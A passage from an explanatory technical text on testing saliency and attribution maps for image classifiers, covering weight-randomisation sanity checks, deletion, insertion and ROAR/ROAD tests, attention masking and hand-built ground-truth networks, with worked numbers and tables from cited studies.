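Because those final layers combine the features into class scores, the map gives little information about why the network chose one class over another. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

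### Integrated gradients keep the shape and lose the signs

Integrated gradients and gradient times input look stable for a different reason. Both multiply something that comes from the network by something that comes from the image, and randomisation changes only the first factor. Take a strip of a digit with four black background pixels, coded as 0, and four white stroke pixels, coded as 1:

| | Background (four pixels) | Stroke 1 | Stroke 2 | Stroke 3 | Stroke 4 |
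|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input, randomised network | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0. If we take absolute values first, it rises to 0.78, because both maps are then dark on the background and bright on the stroke, and a person would see the same digit in both.

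Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in Inception v3. With absolute values, the rank correlation stayed high and the bird remained recognisable after they randomised several blocks. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This fall makes sense because a random output layer gives each feature a positive or negative effect on the class by chance.

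The test result for integrated gradients therefore depends on what the user reads from the map. As Sundararajan and Taly replied, the method passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This supports the method, but not the common practice of showing absolute values.

### When a correct map should stay the same

The randomisation tests assume that a good map must change when what the network learned is removed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the images. An MNIST picture contains only one digit. A random network still responds to its strokes, so the correct maps for the random and the trained network may both show the digit. The same argument applies to a network that has memorised shuffled labels, because the strokes are all it can use to memorise them. ImageNet photographs often have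 a similar problem, because the object that determines the label tends to be alone and in the centre.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to a digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were right 99% of the time.
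- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the object from one fixed group of classes. It was right about 77% of the time.

In their examples, guided backpropagation passed all three tasks. For the pictures of the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, while a random network's map highlighted both. The ordinary gradient gave the same result in the tasks with two objects.

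This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but the evidence is a set of example maps, so it doesn't show how reliably the method does so. The result is also compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Training for these tasks probably taught the convolutional layers to suppress the irrelevant object, and guided backpropagation shows what those layers pass on. If so, the method could help someone compare two networks, but it wouldn't explain why one network preferred "busby" to "panda".

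Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

### Noise gets the best score

A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, examined structural similarity, which for two patches A and B is

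(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's average value, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both patches have the same average, the first fraction is 1. With variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, the second fraction takes these values:

| Relation between the maps before and after randomisation | Covariance | Similarity |
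|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 1 |
| Half of the variation in common | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated noise | 0 | 0.01 |

Low similarity counts as a good result because it means that randomisation changed the map, so a program that ignores the network and draws fresh noise each time does almost as well as possible. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no map can be expected to do better than one with zero covariance. They think plain gradients do so well partly because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

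Running a program twice on the unchanged network easily reveals whether it draws new random noise each time. Noise in a gradient map is harder to detect, because the same image always gives the same gradient. Comparing the unchanged network's maps for slightly altered copies of the image shows how much of the map's change would have happened without randomising the weights.

The ranking of methods can also reverse under another kind of test. Guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues hid the highlighted regions. It also beat integrated gradients in the pixel-removal tests in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026).

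### What survives in a half-randomised network

Randomising from the output layer down has another drawback, which is that much of the original computation remains. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, still trained, and g for the randomised layers above. If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does f, whatever g is. A correct map must leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, they kept the first 12 layers and randomised the rest with five different seeds. A lake surface, skin and grass stayed dark in the maps, and these regions had already contributed little to the output of the trained layers.

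Strongly activated features also tend to remain important when their weights are randomized. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and another has an activation of 1, and both get random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the stronger feature contributes positively, the weaker one contributes at least as much only about 3% of the time. Bright regions in the last trained layer therefore often stay bright in the map.

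Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections bypass the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The maps barely changed either, which is the correct result because the network was still doing much the same thing.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, but they advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of that effect. It also makes sense to compare the network's scores before and after randomisation, because similar maps count against a method only if the scores have changed.

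### Revised tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposed two new versions of the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) develops them further. The new versions address noise, the order in which the layers' weights are randomized, and the choice of similarity measure.

The smooth version reduces noise by sampling before it compares the maps. If a plain gradient scored well only because it was noisy, it should lose that advantage. But the result then applies to the smoothed maps, which may depend on the network differently from the single map a user looks at.

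The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure or order of layers. A trained network's map should have structure that a random network's map lacks. A program that draws noise would fail, as would an edge detector, because their maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. But a correct map can also fail if the trained network responds to a complicated scatter of pixels.

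Binder and colleagues suggest two other fixes. One compares the maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, and the other leaves out whatever passes through the skip connections. Both have to be adapted to each architecture, so they lose the simplicity that made the original test attractive.

### Apple leaves and a hurricane

The original weight test is still in use. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases from leaf photographs with 99.4% accuracy. The table shows the average rank correlation with the original map for 40 images of apple leaves.

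| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (last layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects the structure of the image rather than what the classifier learned. The first two rows support this for the classifier, but the drop from 0.81 to 0.32 suggests that the map depends heavily on trained features further down the network. A map that showed only the edges and texture of the leaf should have changed little at that step too.

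The methods also treat signs differently, since the SmoothGrad maps here used absolute values, while Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence. A random classifier reverses the effect of many features, so their regions disappear from the Grad-CAM map but stay bright in the SmoothGrad map. This may explain part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.39.

The result makes SmoothGrad's success at locating disease in the same study harder to interpret. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. Because diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, a method that responds mainly to the image would also find them. Saini and Manikandan therefore advise caution about SmoothGrad's higher figure.

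They did not compare two randomised networks with each other, so it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.26 is high or low. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, included this comparison when they tested maps for a neural weather model. They randomised all the weights at once, repeated this with five seeds, and computed the correlation between

- the trained model's map and each randomised model's map,
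- the maps of different randomised models, and
- each map and the input data.

For forecasts of temperature and rainfall during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the randomised models' integrated-gradients maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained model's map. Results were similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 with especially large errors, and gradient times input did about as well. The maps' spatial patterns had almost no correlation with the input, although the ranking of weather variables partly followed the size of the input values.

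Integrated gradients probably did better here than in the original study because the comparison used signed values and because weather data has no equivalent of MNIST's black background. Lucatelli and colleagues also avoided rank correlation because the many values close to zero would have inflated it.

Comparing randomised models with each other protects against the noise problem. If a program drew only noise, its maps would have a correlation of about 0 both between trained and randomised models and among the randomised ones, so there would be no gap. But a method that shows no gap has not necessarily failed. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, which depends completely on training, but both correlations would still be close to 0.

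Results for one kind of network may not carry over to another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in an image. Explanations for one of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### A randomised network as the null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making the comparison a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the large number of regions tested.

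For neural networks, the null hypothesis is that the explanation could equally well have come from a random network. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

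The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier used the internal activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. It beat guessing at every layer, but its results were not significantly better at any layer than those from 100 randomised copies of BERT.

For attribution maps, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of changing the inputs. But if each map is compared with its own network, a perfectly accurate map can look no better than chance. In a linear classifier, for example, gradient times input gives exactly the effect of setting each pixel to zero, whatever the weights are. T is then 1 for the trained network and for all 20 randomised ones, which gives p = 21/21 = 1.

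Comparing every map with the effects in the trained network avoids this problem. If the trained network's map has a correlation of 0.6 with those effects, and none of the 20 maps from randomised networks reaches 0.6, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them reach it, p is 4/21, or 0.19. Training would give no advantage to an edge detector, whose 21 maps would all be identical, or to a program that draws noise.

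The map can also be tested against other null hypotheses. Randomising a single block tests that block's contribution, while comparing with a network trained on shuffled labels tests whether the true labels matter. Comparing with a partly trained network can show what later training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all do so.

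### What a pass and a fail allow a user to conclude

If a map passes this test and noise has been ruled out, the image and the network's architecture do not fully determine the map. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, a program that mistakenly explains "cat" when the user asked about "dog" would pass, because the gradient for "cat" also depends on the trained weights.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but only if a correct map should have changed. The network's scores must have changed, the comparison must have kept the signs of the map's values if they carry meaning, and the image must contain something that the trained network uses differently from the randomised one. A map that fails under these conditions cannot help with tasks that depend on what the network learned, such as finding a fault or comparing two versions of a classifier. Adebayo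 and colleagues note that it may still reveal something about the architecture, which affects how even an untrained network responds to an image.

A method can also fail the test for only some layers. SmoothGrad's maps of the apple leaves, for example, depended on the lower layers but largely not on the final one. Such a map can still show where the network finds features, but it is poor evidence about which of those features led to the diagnosis.

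## Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. We can test the highlighted pixels by removing them and seeing whether the network's class score falls (the deletion score), or by adding them to a baseline image and seeing whether it rises (the insertion score). The main difficulty is that removing pixels also damages the picture, which can lower the class score by itself.

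### Running the test

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) introduced an early version with two orders of removal. If the most relevant regions go first, a good map should make the score fall quickly. If the least relevant go first, the score should stay high until near the end. The area between the two curves measures the quality of the map. Petsiuk and colleagues later turned the idea into separate deletion and insertion scores. A full test has seven steps:

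1. Choose the images and the class. Petsiuk and colleagues follow the class that the network predicts for the intact image, and keep to it even if another class overtakes it.
2. Rank the pixels or patches, after deciding whether strongly negative values come first or last.
3. Choose the step size and the share of the image at which to stop.
4. Choose the replacement for deletion and the starting image for insertion.
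5. Run the network after every step and compute the area under the curve.
6. Repeat the test with the pixels in random order.
7. Average over many images, with a confidence interval for the difference between the map and the random order.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a step of 5% changes about 2,500 pixels at once. That is too coarse for a map that makes the score collapse within the first 1%, because the curve looks the same whether the collapse comes after 0.5% or 4%. The area under the curve also depends on where the test stops. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. An area computed over only the first 30% cannot exceed 0.3, so it is not comparable with one computed over all the pixels.

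Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels differently in the two tests. They start the insertion test from a blurred photograph, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval that the network might detect as a balloon. They use a constant value in the deletion test, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

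The random order shows what score to expect without any knowledge of the network. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), random order had an insertion score of 0.233 for one network, compared with 0.154 for occlusion and 0.546 for RISE. Without the random order, occlusion's score might have seemed weak but useful, when it was in fact worse than random.

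The confidence interval should be for the average difference between the two orders' scores on the same images. Suppose deletion scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between images. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the average score is about ±0.04. If the difference between the two orders' scores has a standard deviation of only 0.03, the interval for the average difference is about ±0.006. This interval is narrower because some images are easy for every map and others are hard, and subtracting the scores removes this shared variation.

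Researchers also disagree about which of the two scores to trust. *Look at the Variance!* and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefer deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts from an artificial image. *Making Sense of Dependence* adds that sharp maps tend to score well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which is a good reason to report both scores.

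### Missing evidence or a damaged picture?

A photograph full of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data. The score may therefore fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the network has lost no important evidence.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these networks classified 63.53% of the damaged test photographs correctly. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, but the original network, trained on intact photographs, could not use it.

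Comparing a map with a random order only partly solves the problem, because the shape of the holes matters as well as their area. Cutting out a block of 10 by 10 pixels creates an artificial edge 40 pixels long, while cutting out 100 isolated pixels creates 400 pixels of edge. A speckled map may therefore get a good deletion score partly because it damages the picture in more places.

### Retraining after removal

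Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the replaced pixels were important, the new networks should do badly. They trained five networks for each setting because accuracy varies a little between runs.

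The table shows accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs. Lower is better for the map.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% |
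| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. When the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed from Birdsnap photographs, accuracy was 65.0%, almost as high as with the photographs intact.

The treatment of signs is probably part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels in the basic maps by signed value, so strongly negative pixels came last. If four pixels have values of 5, 0.1, −0.1 and −5, removing the top three leaves the −5 pixel, which has one of the two strongest effects. The pixels left in the real photographs may likewise have been concentrated on the object. When the researchers squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three methods did slightly better than random. The result is therefore evidence against signed rankings as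 much as against the methods.

The large improvement came from squaring the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, so that positive and negative gradients don't cancel out. Squaring alone did not produce it. VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients instead, which is almost the same calculation when the average gradient is close to zero. Both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues left open why this happened.

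### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures how much useful information remains in the images, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose s is the evidence for a class, n is a disturbance such as the lighting, and an image has three pixels:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = s − n, x₃ = n

A network that computes x₁ − x₃ gets exactly s. If we set x₃ to zero, its output becomes s + n, so the network depends on x₃. But a network retrained without x₃ can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2, which also equals s. Its accuracy does not fall, so a map that correctly highlighted x₃ would score poorly on ROAR.

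Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. Removing more and more of the image can reveal the second case, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. This is a reasonable defence of conclusions drawn from a drop in accuracy, but a result with no drop is still ambiguous.

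Their artificial example has the same ambiguity. Only 4 of its 16 features contained the signal, but a shared disturbance affected all 16. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the 12 uninformative features first, and they took this as a failure of the ordinary test. But the original model may have used those 12 features to cancel out the disturbance, in which case removing them took away something it relied on.

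The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of pixel removal, with three runs of each combination. This required 120 rounds of training, too many to run the test on ImageNet.

### When the hole gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test cuts it out. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a bad result.

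They describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. For the modified image x′, the class C and the mask M:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. In the left-or-right example, this term is 0 because the object is gone. The second term is 1 bit because the mask itself reveals the class. The last term is the information the mask would add once the modified image is known. With a visible hole, it is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If nobody could tell where the hole had been, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would correctly be 0.

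The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from the masks alone, without the photographs' colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The ROAD test ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It also adds a little random noise so that the network can't recognise the exact averages.

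Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and computed the correlations between the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
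| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the order of removal and the decision to retrain changed the ranking of methods almost completely. With ROAD's filling, retraining made so little difference that the researchers dropped it. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

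The change of filling also reversed some conclusions. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four variants with a constant colour but the best with ROAD's filling, where the squared version came third. But squaring still gave one of the best results for guided backpropagation, so ROAD does not fully overturn ROAR's finding.

### A bias towards blurry maps

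Maps with large, connected regions also score better on both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo ran ROAR on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, with two kinds of random removal, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels.

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
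| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle does so much better because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Removing 90% of the pixels at random still leaves a few in most parts of the bird, while a large rectangle can remove the whole bird. A map that beats random pixels in ROAR may therefore do so largely because of the shape of its regions. This could explain part of the result for squared SmoothGrad, whose masks removed whole objects.

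Song and colleagues next blurred existing maps slightly, without using the network or the photograph. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Its maps did slightly worse in ROAR than Grad-CAM and extremal masks, but about as well after smoothing.

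Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that blurring a map cannot add information about the network. A better ROAR result therefore does not prove that the map is more informative. Blurring might still make a noisy map more useful, just as averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate without adding data. But the random rectangles contain no information about the network, so their success must come from the shape of the removed region.

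A fairer control mask would have the same shape as the regions the map highlights. The tester could move the original mask to another part of the photograph, or use the map of a different photograph, and compare the drops in score.

### Removing patches inside a transformer

With a vision transformer, part of an image can be removed without painting over it. The network divides the image into patches and combines information from them using attention weights that add up to 1. Attention masking sets the weight of a removed patch to zero and rescales the others. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves the other two with 0.6 and 0.4. The removed patch needs no replacement colour, so the network does not process a black square in its place.

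Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with ordinary replacement on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% from 116 test scans and averaged the deletion scores over the three classes. The "black" and "white" replacement values were far outside the test scans' brightness range, and the third replacement was the darkest value in each scan. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over the image.

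| How they removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM seems hardly better than chance. Its 95% interval is 0.338 to 0.356, which overlaps the random order's interval of 0.348 to 0.363. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is clearly better, at 0.314 to 0.358 against 0.479 to 0.546 for the random order. HiResCAM is slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with attention masking. The maps and the network were the same in every row.

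Grad-CAM's score barely changes, from 0.347 to 0.336. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random order, whose score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Without the random order as a control, the black test and the attention test would have looked equally favourable to Grad-CAM.

The likely reason is that a few black patches anywhere in the scan are enough to ruin the network's prediction. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan, the average over the three classes would be 1/3, or about 0.33. All the methods scored close to this in the black test, from 0.346 to 0.358. When any damage ruins the prediction almost at once, the order of removal can make little difference, so the black test provides little evidence about whether Grad-CAM's map is faithful.

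The ranking of the best methods also depended on the test. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers, both scored 0.336 with attention masking. Over the first 30% of the patches, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, with 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals.

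Grad-CAM did well partly because its maps used information about the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order. Comparing a map for one class with a map that is the same for every class is therefore somewhat unfair to the second.

The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map should be faithful to whatever the network has learned, even if the network is often wrong. This is right in principle, and the effect of black patches is real for this network. But a more accurate network might respond differently to damaged scans, so the methods may rank differently on it. With so many errors, it also matters a great deal whether a tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct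 one.

Attention masking works only for networks that use attention, and an image with missing patches can still be unlike the images the network was trained on. A more thorough solution is to train the network on inputs with missing parts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained a language model to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it.

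### Judging a mask by the score it optimised

Deletion scores need particular care when the map comes from an optimiser. A deletion mask is made by searching for pixels whose removal lowers the class score, so a good deletion score shows that the search worked, but not that the network normally uses those pixels as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues say the aim of deletion is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is also the aim of an adversarial attack.

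With invented numbers, two masks for a photograph of a dog might compare like this:

| | Scattered dots | Dog's head |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 2% | 8% |
| Probability of "dog" after removing it | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "dog" with only this part sharp and the rest blurred | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The dots get the best deletion score, but the dog is barely recognisable from them. Similarly, removing the smoothness penalty from I-GOS improved its deletion score but made its insertion score much worse.

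Insertion is an independent check only if the optimiser did not also use it. iGOS++ and AHA include both deletion and insertion in their objectives, so we should expect them to do well on both. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* uses the two scores to train the classifier itself.

A test of a mask has to differ from the objective used to find it. Using new photographs isn't enough, because the search starts again for each one. A tester can instead change what replaces the removed pixels, shift the image by a few pixels, or turn the mask into a plain region before removing it, as Fong and Vedaldi did. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* used ROAR to judge extremal masks, which also avoids reusing the objective, although ROAR is biased toward smooth maps.

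Choosing settings by their deletion score causes a milder version of the same problem. If a researcher tries ten noise levels for SmoothGrad and reports the best score, part of its advantage is luck. Choosing the noise level on one set of photographs and reporting the score on another does help in this case.

### Why the criteria disagree

Better replacements and controls remove only some of the disagreement between tests. Even with ROAD's filling, results from the two orders of removal had a correlation of only about 0.6. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that much of the remaining disagreement arises because the tests check different claims, not because of measurement error.

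They examined eight criteria and sorted them into three groups:

- Correspondence: the numbers in the map should predict how much the score changes.
- Dependence: removing the highlighted features should lower the score.
- Retained support: the highlighted features should keep the score high on their own, or changing the other features should make little difference.

Their example has four features and a full score of 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. Three maps rank the features differently. The table gives the score when only a map's top two features remain, and when only those two are removed. The last two columns give the areas under the full deletion and insertion curves, calculated from the same example.

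| Map | Values for features 1 to 4 | Only the top two kept | Top two removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 6 | 1 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Whether map B or map C is better depends on the test. B is better at picking features that are enough on their own, since keeping only its top two gives a score of 7, compared with 6 for C. C is better at picking features the score depends on, since removing its top two lowers the score to 1, compared with 5 for B.

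Map A exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature, so it scores perfectly on a correspondence test that removes one feature at a time. But its top two features are the worst pair in both of the other tests. Over the full curves, A has the best deletion area and the worst insertion area, and B has the reverse. The results differ because a feature's effect depends on which others are present, not because of unfamiliar images or sampling error.

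Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion must depend on the intended use. They discuss the notices that American lenders must send to people whose loan applications they reject. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would not learn that it was worth checking.

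The same reasoning applies to images. An insertion test is needed to find out whether a lesion alone is enough for a diagnosis, and a deletion test to find out whether the diagnosis would survive without it. Choosing the test before seeing the results also prevents researchers from picking whichever one favours the map they prefer.

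## From a map to a claim about the network

Someone who judges a map with a deletion or insertion test doesn't know which pixels the network uses. Some researchers have removed this uncertainty by designing the network or its training data so that they know in advance which pixels it uses.

### A network set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of an image classifier by hand. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels.

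The network recognises a colour by checking its red, green and blue values separately. For whole numbers, the function

I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the value 5, the network computes ReLU(I_>4(x) − I_>5(x)), which is 0 for x = 4, 1 for x = 5 and 0 for x = 6. A pixel counts towards a colour only if all three of its values match. Later layers add up the pixels of each colour, and the totals are the logits.

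We therefore know the correct map. Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability by the same amount, pixels of the other three colours lower it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues scored maps by precision (how much of the attribution lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully it covers them). A method passed if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5.

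| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as baseline, failed with black |
| DeepSHAP, a fast estimate of Shapley values | Found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how a program had divided the image into segments |
| Grad-CAM | Passed for pixels that raise the score, though its maps were blurry |
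| Extremal masks | Passed for pixels that raise the score, but also covered many others |

The true background has red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255, so it looks almost black. Yet using pure black as the baseline made integrated gradients fail, because Zhang and colleagues had designed the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, and black was one of them. Trained networks often respond to unfamiliar images in the same way. The extremal masks may have had a similar problem, because blurring the patches mixes their colours into new ones.

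Failing this test is a reason to doubt the method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary classifiers, because they don't count pixels one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand because a trained network may not use the features its designers expect it to use. In one of their datasets, an object in the centre and another at the edge both indicated the class. A trained network classified every image correctly, but it did no better than guessing when the edge object was missing. A correct map of this network would leave out the central object, and a researcher who relied on the design of the dataset would mistakenly judge that map wrong.

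### Planting a cue in photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained their networks on data that allowed only one way to predict the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the labels. They then altered a region in every photograph with one of the two labels by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that classifies over 95% of new photographs correctly must be using something in that region.

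Of 100 networks, 70 passed this mark. Almost all of the attribution in their maps should have been in the altered region, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the attribution in the altered region, compared with 40% for a random map, since the region covered an average of 40% of the image.

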